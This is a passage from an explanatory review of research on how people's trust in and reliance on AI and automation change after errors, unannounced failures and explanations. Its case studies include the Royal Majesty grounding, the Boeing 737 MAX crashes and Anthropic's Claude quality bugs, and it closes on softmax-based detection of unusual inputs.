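Li and Steyvers inferred people's beliefs from their judgements of "correct" or "wrong". Learning looks much less smooth when researchers ask people directly what they believe. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked with AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each trial, people saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, found out whether it was right and then rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials.

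The researchers compared the changes with a Bayesian benchmark, which treats a person's starting belief as if it rested on a certain number of past observations. If someone starts at 70% and that belief counts as ten observations, one error should move them to 64%, since 7 of 11 answers would then have been right. On average, people's ratings moved about half as far as the benchmark. The ratings that changed at all moved 95% as far on average, but this doesn't show that people reason almost perfectly when they do update, because excluding the unchanged ratings removes the weakest responses.

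People were more likely to change their ratings when the outcome was further from what they had expected. Someone who left a rating unchanged could still have changed their mind slightly, since people round their answers and may not bother to move a slider by two points. But the people who never changed their ratings in 30 trials started about 30 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy and finished just as far away, so their ratings didn't stay the same because they were already right. The others narrowed their gap to 21 points.

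People's behaviour can also stay the same when their reported beliefs change. Biswas and colleagues describe this as a separate way for learning to fail, but they did not test it. Rechkemmer and Yin found a similar gap in an experiment, where displaying higher confidence raised people's belief in the predictions but did not reliably lead them to follow more of them.

### Learning without feedback

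This learning depends on finding out whether the system was right. Li and Steyvers' participants found out within moments, 50 times in a row. In many real tasks, feedback comes late or never. A doctor may wait months to discover that a diagnosis was wrong, and someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a long document rarely reads the document to check. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder in such cases. In their model, a person who sees no outcomes has no prediction errors, so b and w stay at their starting values. When an AI stated 50% confidence in an answer, that person would estimate a 65% chance that it was right, and they would go on accepting many of an overconfident AI's mistakes.

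Some experience is not always enough, either. In a skin-lesion study, described under "When do warnings stop working?", short experience did not improve calibration.

Feedback can also cover only some of a system's outputs. If the clinic checks only its 170 flagged images, it will find that 90 of the flags were false alarms, but it won't discover the 20 errors among the unflagged images unless patients come back with something the model missed. Its staff could come to underrate the flags and trust the unflagged outputs too much.

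Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people get little feedback on a model's performance, they judge it partly by whether it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure of their own answer. This is reasonable for someone whose confident answers are usually right. But if a pharmacist and her dosing program both rely on the same outdated limit for a drug, she will take each wrong dose the program approves as evidence that it works.

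## What does an unannounced failure do to trust?

Li and Steyvers' learning model predicts that a pharmacist who discovers that her dosing program gave a confident wrong answer will trust the program less and pay less attention to its stated confidence. Several experiments show how people respond after discovering such an error.

### A betting game

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they had won. The questions were invented and lacked key information, so nobody could know the answers and the confidence score was the only useful clue.

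In the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer with a confidence above 45% and rejected the rest would judge about 91% of answers correctly. The control group saw about 18 wrong answers over the session, but their bets rose as they learned to read the confidence scores.

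Another group saw ten questions of this kind, then five wrong answers in a row with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more ordinary questions. Their later bets averaged 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and they won 78% of their bets, compared with 89%. A further group saw five correct answers with confidence between 10% and 40% instead of the confident errors. After the 15th question, the control group gained 5.2 cents per question, the group that saw underconfident correct answers gained 4.2 cents, and the group that saw confident errors gained 4.0 cents.

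The figure of 78% may overstate the lasting damage to people's judgement, because it may include the five misleading questions, on which most people would have bet wrongly. In a separate breakdown, the group with five confident errors won 86% of its bets up to question 40 and 90% after that, against 92% for the control group throughout.

Participants bet on their own judgement of each answer, so someone who was sure the AI was wrong could bet 10 cents on that. Smaller bets therefore show that people were less sure they could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, not that they thought it was usually wrong.

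### How many errors does it take?

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors, with 27 to 39 people in each group. The bets in this table come from the last 20 questions, long after the confident errors ended. The gains cover the 19th question to the end.

| Confident errors | Average bet, last 20 questions | Bets won, last 20 questions | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
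| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

After one confident error, bets fell by an estimated 0.5 cents. This drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but a group of 27 people is too small to rule out a modest effect. The estimated drop was 0.8 cents after three errors and 1.4 cents after five. It was no larger after seven or nine, although earnings kept falling.

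By the end, people who had seen five confident errors had largely relearned how to read the AI's confidence scores. They judged its answers almost as well as the control group did, but still bet less. If bet size were unrelated to whether a bet was right, the figures for the last 20 questions would imply gains of about 5.7 cents per question in the control group and 4.2 cents in the five-error group. Smaller bets account for about 1.2 cents of that 1.5-cent difference, and worse judgement accounts for the rest.

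Sessions averaged less than seven minutes, so "long after" means a few minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses, as with a search engine, might weaken the effect. A study from Paderborn (see "When do warnings stop working?") also found that trust did not fully return.

### Does the loss spread?

A person who catches a chatbot in a confident mistake about arithmetic might reasonably go on trusting its answers about history. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether people make this distinction by mixing trivia and mathematics questions, labelling each by type, and limiting the confident errors to one type. Afterwards, people bet an average of 5.0 cents on questions of the affected type and 5.4 cents on the other.

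Compared with each person's earlier bets, the drop was 0.94 cents for the affected type of question and 0.53 cents for the other. More than half of the loss therefore carried over to questions on which the AI had never made a confident error, even though labels made the two types easy to tell apart. Users of a real system often have to work out for themselves which questions belong together, so they may be even less able to limit their distrust to the affected type.

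### Was the missing warning to blame?

People who saw confident errors in this experiment may have lowered their bets partly because the AI had just made more errors than usual, so the experiment doesn't show how much silent failures alone damage trust. All five of the special answers this group saw were wrong, whereas an ordinary run of five would contain 1.5 wrong answers on average. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed a group that saw five wrong answers in a row with low confidence.

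Two of the other groups give some indirect evidence. Control participants saw many wrong answers, always with a confidence of 55% or less, and their bets still went up, so errors shown with low confidence evidently need not stop people from learning to use a system. People who saw five underconfident correct answers had seen fewer errors than the control group but still earned about a cent less per question, so misleading confidence can do harm without extra errors. The loss after confident errors was only slightly larger, which suggests that poor performance may not explain most of it. But learning to doubt high scores and learning to doubt low ones could work differently, so this comparison can't replace the missing group. The experiments under "Do flags on doubtful outputs keep reliance appropriate?" vary accuracy and confidence separately.

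The AI's expected calibration error was almost the same for every group, because a few misleading answers among 60 barely change an average. A developer who monitored only calibration error could easily miss the answers that cost users a fifth of their earnings.

### Leaving an algorithm after seeing it err

People may give up on a system even though it performs better than the alternative. In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast real outcomes and could tie their bonus to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human, usually themselves. In some studies they forecast how well business students had done after admission, and in others how US states ranked by number of airline passengers.

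Before choosing, people saw the model's forecasts and errors, made their own forecasts and saw their own errors, did both, or did neither. The model was more accurate than people in every study. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's on the student task and almost twice as much error on the airline task.

The largest study, with 1,036 people, used the airline task. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of its raw data, confirms the published results and reports the underlying numbers.

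| What people saw before choosing | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 54% |
| Only their own forecasts | 60% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 44% |
| Both | 42% |

Seeing the model's errors made people less likely to choose it, but seeing their own larger errors did not make them less likely to choose their own forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model and the human make forecasts saw the model do better. Seeing the model perform also reduced people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human perform reduced confidence in the human in only one.

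People expected far too much of the model. In the airline study, those who had seen no forecasts thought it would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about 6. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15. Seeing errors therefore made people's trust better calibrated, because their beliefs moved closer to the truth, but made their reliance less appropriate, because they made worse choices. This is possible because a good choice between two forecasters depends on how they compare, and people had corrected their view of only the model.

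Dietvorst and colleagues did not test the effect of silent failure itself. Their model gave a single number with no sign of doubt, and there was no comparison group whose model marked its doubtful forecasts. People also had to accept or reject the model for as many as ten forecasts at once, so they could not follow it on easy cases and overrule it on hard ones. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. The all-or-nothing choice may therefore exaggerate how readily people would abandon a system they could overrule case by case.

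### How well has algorithm aversion held up?

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large airline study partly because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. Later work has been mixed. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, describe people's reactions to erring algorithms as robust. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports experiments in which researchers told people about the AI's past error, and aversion disappeared as that error became smaller.

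The conference paper *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* found the opposite effect in the common situation where people receive advice and decide how far to follow it, rather than handing over the whole decision. In most studies of this situation, people either prefer advice that supposedly comes from an algorithm or make no distinction. The paper suggests that aversion may be rare in these studies because few of them let people see that the algorithm is good but imperfect. In the paper's preregistered experiment, which was designed to give aversion the best chance of appearing, people still preferred the algorithm.

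These results may be compatible, because someone can refuse to hand ten decisions to a flawed model and still take its advice seriously on each one. Most systems that show flags give advice in this way, since a flag is useful only to a person who can respond to it. The original studies are therefore weak evidence that users will stop using such a system after an error.

The term "algorithm aversion" adds to the confusion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US Military Academy cadets with the general public, counts any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. By that measure, aversion was more common than following wrong advice in both groups. But this is a measure of under-reliance, which can occur even when people haven't seen the system fail.

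One explanation for aversion is that people think machines can't learn from mistakes. Participants in the 2015 studies rated human forecasters as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that showing people an algorithm's ability to learn made them less averse to it. If this is right, a silent failure may do lasting damage to trust partly because nothing suggests that the system, or anyone responsible for it, has detected the error.

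### When the error occurs and how serious it is

The betting game treated all errors as equally serious, but outside the laboratory some mistakes are far worse than others. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. The AI either made no mistakes or made one, on the first image, the last image or a random one. The mistake was always to label something harmless as dangerous. A separate group of 117 people had rated the possible mistakes as severe or not.

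Participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5 at the end. The average was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. Trust was 2.72 after a severe error on the last image and 3.35 after a minor error in the same place. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one".

A mistake on the first image reduced trust less, on average, than one on the last image. Some people said that the correct answers afterwards had won them over, but others in the military scenario remained wary. The difference may come from the order of events or from the timing of the single trust rating. People who saw the error last gave their rating straight afterwards, whereas those who saw it first rated their trust after 13 correct classifications. The experiment can't show whether a late error causes more lasting damage or whether trust would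 have recovered just as well after 13 more images.

The results were clearest in the military scenario, where a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points on a five-point scale compared with no error. In the social media scenario, the drop was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgive such errors more readily when less is at stake. They may be right, but some of the apparent forgiveness could reflect a lack of data, because each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. A drop of 0.55 points is also not small on this scale, and the scenario made no significant difference in the overall analysis.

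One unannounced error can therefore matter, even though a single confident error had no detectable effect in the betting game. Players in that game lost only a few cents on an invented trivia question, while the military participants were imagining that lives were at risk. The two studies also measured different things. Freel and colleagues asked how people felt about the classifier but did not test whether they would follow it less on another set of images.

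### People who keep relying after a failure

In other work, cited by Freel and colleagues, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people still relied on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. The failure may still have reduced their trust, because people can keep relying on a system after they stop trusting it, as in the example of the pharmacist on a short-staffed night.

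Experience can also increase trust in a flawed system if its faults are predictable. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, review a study of logistics professionals whose trust in an AI planning system grew over time, although its suggestions were imperfect. They learned to anticipate these suggestions and make small adjustments. Professional dancers similarly came to trust an erratic robot as they got better at predicting its movements. Unlike the participants in the betting game after the confident errors, both groups had a way to tell when the machine would go wrong.

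*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that errors gradually reduced people's use of a generative AI tool but did not make them abandon it. In the experiment, 577 people saw the tool make ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, knowing they would earn 50 cents for each one that came out right. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

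People who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Actual bids were lower in every group, but they fell by only 6 cents across the groups instead of 20, so by this standard people underreacted to additional errors. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

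Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to do more damage than errors on complicated ones, because people are surprised when a machine fails at something easy. The difference was about one cent and not statistically significant. One explanation they offer is that the pattern of errors was just as visible on easy diagrams as on hard ones, so people could be equally certain about what the tool could do. This fits the findings about the dancers and the logistics staff. Errors may reduce reliance less when people can see which kinds of cases produce them, even if those aren't the cases they expected.

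In these studies, several confident errors in a row, or one severe error at the end, clearly reduced trust. But people don't always abandon a system after an unannounced failure. Whether they do depends on what else they could use, whether they can overrule the system case by case, and whether they can predict its next mistake.

### Can an explanation afterwards replace a warning?

Developers often can't warn users about an error because nothing in the system detected it. They can still explain or apologise once somebody finds it. Doing so can win back trust, but trust alone does not help people decide which outputs to follow.

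In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues reported three studies of students who used an automated decision aid. The students tended to trust the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. This explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve trust.

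Like a general notice, an explanation of this kind doesn't identify which outputs are wrong, but it can still help if users can recognise when the cause is present. A pharmacist who learns that her program has an outdated limit for one drug can check every prescription for that drug. If the developer tells her only that the program sometimes uses old data, she has an explanation for the last error but can't tell which prescriptions to check.

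Tabatabaei and colleagues compared silence with two kinds of spoken message in an experiment with a real robot. Fifty-four people each solved six picture puzzles with a one-armed robot that placed some of the pieces. In three of the puzzles, the researchers made the robot fail by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or not picking one up. Sometimes the robot carried on without comment. Sometimes it said vaguely that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any fixes needed. Sometimes it named the error, apologised and, if a piece was misplaced or missing, fixed the problem itself.

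When the robot misplaced or dropped a piece, trust was higher after either message than after silence. Naming and fixing the error did not raise trust significantly more than the vague message did. When the robot froze, neither message made a detectable difference, perhaps because the robot had already resumed work and there was nothing left to fix.

The vague message gave no cause, but it arrived while the person could still correct the puzzle. Its success suggests that people want a prompt signal of trouble more than a detailed explanation. However, the researchers had told participants beforehand that the robot could detect some of its mistakes, which may have made its silence more irritating. The failures were also in plain view. Someone who sees a robot arm close on empty air knows without a message that something has gone wrong, whereas a user often can't see that a diagnosis is wrong.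 And the study measured how people rated the robot, not whether they checked its work more carefully.

Research on repairing trust is hard to summarise, partly because studies use different messages. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares several messages for a robot that takes a package to the wrong room. One short explanation was that the robot had mixed up the room numbers. A longer one was that a smudge on its cameras had caused the error, which would not happen again because a member of staff had cleaned the lens. The longer explanation gives people more information, but it also includes a promise that another failure could break.

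Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than one that had offered no response. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring people's trust in a robot's ability as failures accumulate. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews earlier work in which repair strategies did not restore trust to its level before the failure. A developer who can't yet prevent or detect a fault therefore has good reason not to promise that it won't recur.

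Less is known about chatbots. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared different apologies from a chatbot after a user had pointed out its mistake. People broadly preferred an apology that explained what had gone wrong, but they disagreed about the right response when the chatbot had made something up. Every condition included an apology, and the study measured which wording people liked rather than whether they trusted or used the chatbot appropriately afterwards. The user had also already noticed the error, which is harder than deciding how to respond to it.

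Restoring trust achieves little on its own, as the clinic example shows. Without flags, the clinic was equally well off following every output or checking every image. If staff discover an error and start checking everything, an apology that persuades them to follow every output again does not help the clinic overall, because they spend less time checking but miss diagnoses. An explanation would help as much as the flags did only if staff could use it to decide which images to check. For instance, if they learned that most errors came from photographs taken in poor light, they could pick out those photographs themselves.

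## What happens when nobody notices the failure?

In most of the experiments described so far, people lost trust because they found out about an error, often within seconds. An error that nobody notices does not reduce trust at the time. It may even increase trust, because the user counts it as another success.

Li and Steyvers' learning model gives a rough idea of the effect. In the earlier example, discovering an error stated at 90% confidence cut a person's belief in the next such answer from 89% to 76%. If she had thought the wrong answer was right, her belief would have risen to 90%, and after ten such answers in a row it would have reached 95%. If she had then discovered that the next one was wrong, her belief would have fallen only to 87%, close to the original 89%.

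In this model, a good record reduces the trust lost after a single error, even if the record is false. But the model doesn't cover cases where people discover many past errors at once, or learn of them through a disaster. In those cases, not announcing failures could lead to over-reliance and then a larger loss of trust.

### Why people stop checking

Complacency is the tendency to check a system less after it has performed well for a long time. Checking less can be sensible, although the word implies blame. In the clinic example, a check was worthwhile only when the chance of error was above 10%. Suppose a new user doesn't know how reliable a system is and estimates its error rate by Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of an error after n faultless outputs at 1/(n + 2). After nine faultless outputs, her estimate is 1/11, or about 9%, and she stops checking. If a fault then makes half the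 outputs wrong, her estimate stays at 9% because she is no longer checking.

Random spot checks can reveal a failure, but slowly. Someone who checks one output in 20 will miss 19 errors, on average, before catching the first. If the fault makes a fifth of the outputs wrong, that will take about 100 outputs.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied complacency in a 1993 experiment on a simulated flight task. People who had other tasks to do missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied, because steady performance gave them little reason to keep checking it.

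In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further problem. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over in rare, difficult situations. Operators lose the practice that routine work gave them, so their skills have faded by the time they have to take over. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated plants need more training than before. She also pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

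Her argument also applies to systems with flags. If the clinic's specialist looks only at the 170 flagged images, she sees a high proportion of hard cases and gets little practice with ordinary ones. Good flags may also make people complacent about unflagged outputs, which is covered under "Do flags on doubtful outputs keep reliance appropriate?".

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The following night it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

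According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose within about an hour of departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The autopilot used these estimates and no longer corrected for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west. Nobody noticed the error for more than 33 hours, rather than the 24 that Lee and See give.

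When the receiver lost its signal, it chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen, but it was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The receiver closed a switch that could have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had never connected one. The main console went on showing the ship on its planned route. The NTSB called this a "silent" failure, although one instrument displayed the problem throughout the voyage.

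As a safeguard, the autopilot made a separate dead-reckoning estimate and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both estimates used the same speed and compass data, so they agreed. The captain had the officers plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so this safeguard failed in a similar way. The screen they were reading showed the warning letters, yet all of them testified that they had not seen them.

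The officers could have checked the ship's position against Loran-C, a second, independent radio navigation system on board, which showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. The officers had other chances to notice the error on the last evening.

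| Time | What happened | Response on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| About 18:45 | A buoy appeared on radar where the officer expected the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the right one. | The chief officer took it for the expected buoy without confirming it by eye. |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights not normally visible from the lanes. | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. |
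| About 21:45 | The captain asked about the next buoy, which nobody had seen. | The second officer said he had seen it. |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead. | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. |
| 22:20 | The ship veered off course. | The second officer switched to manual steering. |
| 22:25 | The ship ran aground. | |

The second officer later explained his false report by saying he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He trusted the display enough to conclude that the radar had probably missed the buoy. The depth alarm might have alerted him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at its harbour setting of zero.

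The NTSB suggested that the officers no longer saw a need for two independent sources of position because GPS had served them well for three and a half years. They had also learned to expect signs of a GPS failure, because when the receiver had briefly lost its signal on earlier voyages, the position alarm had usually sounded and the radar map had jumped about. This time neither happened, and the officers probably took this as evidence that all was well. A warning that usually works can therefore make people less likely to suspect a failure that doesn't trigger it.

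The autopilot's manufacturer had foreseen some of this. Its manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

Nobody measured the officers' trust in GPS after the grounding. The captain first learned of the error after the ship ran aground, when he had the GPS and Loran-C positions checked. The NTSB called for systems that compare independent position receivers and for alarms that continue until someone silences them, but did not recommend giving up automated navigation. These changes would make reliance more appropriate whether or not they restored trust.

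### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Unlike the Royal Majesty's officers, who received too little warning, the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 received many warnings, but none identified the fault. Their Boeing 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the crash and published its findings in the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engineers had replaced the left sensor the day before, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. A program called MCAS read only one sensor at a time. When the angle seemed too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

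The flight recorder stored both readings, which differed from the take-off run onwards, but the cockpit did not display the discrepancy. Earlier 737s had an "AOA DISAGREE" message for this situation, but on the MAX it worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not. Instead, the pilots saw messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The control column also shook continuously to warn of a stall, although the aircraft was not close to one.

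The pilots had little chance of inferring the cause from these signs, because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. KNKT thought this might mean the pilots had lost confidence in their instruments. The altitude on the controller's radar came from the aircraft itself, so asking for it was a less independent check than it seemed.

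Each time the captain used a switch to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset and could push it down again five seconds after he stopped. He kept control for several minutes but didn't explain the repeated corrections when he handed over to the first officer. The first officer corrected too little, and the nose dropped until he could no longer hold it up by pulling on the column.

The crew on the previous flight had faced the same fault and survived. MCAS activated 12 times over about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they switched off the electric system that moved the tail and flew on to Jakarta. Afterwards they reported some of the problems, but not the shaking column or the switches they had used, so the next crew had no way of knowing how they had handled the failure. They also couldn't report the "AOA DISAGREE" message, because it never appeared, and only the repair procedure for that message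 would have fixed the fault.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted movements of the tail and correct them within seconds. Its engineers tested such movements in a simulator, but not the faulty sensor reading that could cause them and set off other alarms too. Like Bainbridge's operators, the pilots had to step in when the automation failed, but they had never learned that it existed.

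After the crash, Boeing issued a bulletin stressing the procedure that could stop the unwanted movement. The bulletin could help only pilots who recognised the situation in time. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar sensor error. The two accidents killed 346 people and led to the worldwide grounding of the aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*.

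Reliance on the aircraft continued for more than four months after the first crash, then stopped almost completely when authorities grounded it. The grounding was their decision, so it doesn't show how far pilots or passengers had lost trust. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee's leaders extended the blame beyond the faulty program, MCAS, to Boeing's engineers, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the US aviation regulator. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it turns on only if both sensors agree, and so that pilots can always override it.

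Neither accident can show how often unnoticed failures end badly, because investigators rarely study a ship that drifts off course but still reaches port. They also know how the voyage ended when they look for missed signs. But their reports show in detail how a system can have information that something is wrong without getting it to the people who need it.

### When a chatbot gets worse

The operators of an AI service can also miss its failures. In August 2025, some users of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, began to complain that its answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate bugs.

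The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of that model's requests. The second bug sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third could keep the model from selecting the most probable next word.

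Users will almost certainly notice Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence, but an answer that is merely worse than it should have been has no such obvious sign of failure. Even Anthropic's own tests did not capture the decline in Claude's answers, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The first bug affected users unevenly, which probably helped some of them notice it. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual, and the company received contradictory reports.

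Users eventually got only a general warning. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of dated notices about the incident, named an affected model but could not identify which past answers users should recheck. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the detailed account in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a blog post named after Anthropic's own, but wrote that the company's reputation for reliable service had taken "a notable hit". This is one observer's judgement and does not measure users' trust.

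A similar episode followed in spring 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that, in sessions left idle for over an hour, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.
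- On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which made the code worse.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Again, users reported the decline before the company could reproduce it.

The company explained the first change in a message inside the product and later added notices telling people how to change the setting, but most users kept the new default. Some may have preferred faster answers.

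One of the company's broader tests later showed that the instruction to write less had reduced performance by 3%. A single user could hardly detect a change of that size. Suppose a tool's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, a user would have to score about 2,900 tasks before the change and another 2,900 after it. People are more likely to notice a fault that causes a cluster of obvious errors, as happened when the deleted reasoning made the model forgetful and repetitive.

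Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. Others felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. One welcomed the explanation but did not trust that all the problems had been fixed. These reactions suggest that a late admission can damage trust in the company as well as in its product, but they come from people who chose to complain, so they don't show how common such feelings were. The head of a security firm was concerned that novice programmers would not catch the flaws in Claude's code, in which case they would have had no reason to trust it less.

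### Do trust and use move together?

Surveys show that people can use AI more while trusting it less. In 2025 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked more than 49,000 developers worldwide whether they used AI tools in their development work and how much they trusted the accuracy of their output.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% |
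| Distrust it | 31% | 46% |

A developer, like the pharmacist bound by hospital rules, may keep using a tool she distrusts, perhaps because it saves time even after she has checked the code it writes. The survey also counts plans to use the tools as use, and it doesn't measure whether people accept the output unchecked. Rising use and falling trust could therefore mean that developers are relying on the tools more appropriately, or that they have doubts but no time to act on them.

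The respondents were volunteers, and the survey did not follow the same people from one year to the next, so part of the change may come from differences in who answered. Such figures also can't show the effect of a single failure. Stack Overflow published the 2025 results in July, before Anthropic's August faults, but even a September survey could not have separated those faults from everything else developers had experienced or read about. Surveys are weakest on failures that nobody noticed, because people can't report an error they never found.

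## Can a model tell that an input is unusual?

The clinic example assumed a detector that flagged 80 of the model's 100 errors and only 90 of its 900 correct outputs. Such a detector is hard to build because detectors usually have little information besides the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Most research on the problem concerns image classifiers. The section "How should chatbots and AI agents signal doubt?" covers chatbots, which can also state doubt in words.

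### How a classifier computes a probability

A classifier gives each class it knows a score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. If z_k is the logit for class k and there are K classes, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)].

The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability to 87%.

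Exponentials grow so fast that a small lead in logits becomes a large lead in probability. If one digit's logit is 4.5 higher than those of the other nine, which are all equal, its probability is 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier assigned its answers this same probability, on average, when the input was random noise.

Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. An image that fits "3" well might get a logit of 10 for "3" and 5.5 for every other digit. An image that fits nothing might get −10 for "3" and −14.5 for the rest. Softmax gives "3" a probability of 91% in both cases. Some detectors therefore use the highest logit instead of the highest probability. In the lecture *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) reports that the highest logit worked slightly better in his group's experience.

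### Ranking outputs by their highest probability

A classifier's probabilities can be too high and still help detect errors and unusual inputs, as long as they are higher when the classifier is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the highest softmax probability tended to be lower for misclassified and unusual inputs than for correctly classified ones. They therefore proposed using this probability as a simple detector, and researchers still compare new methods with it.

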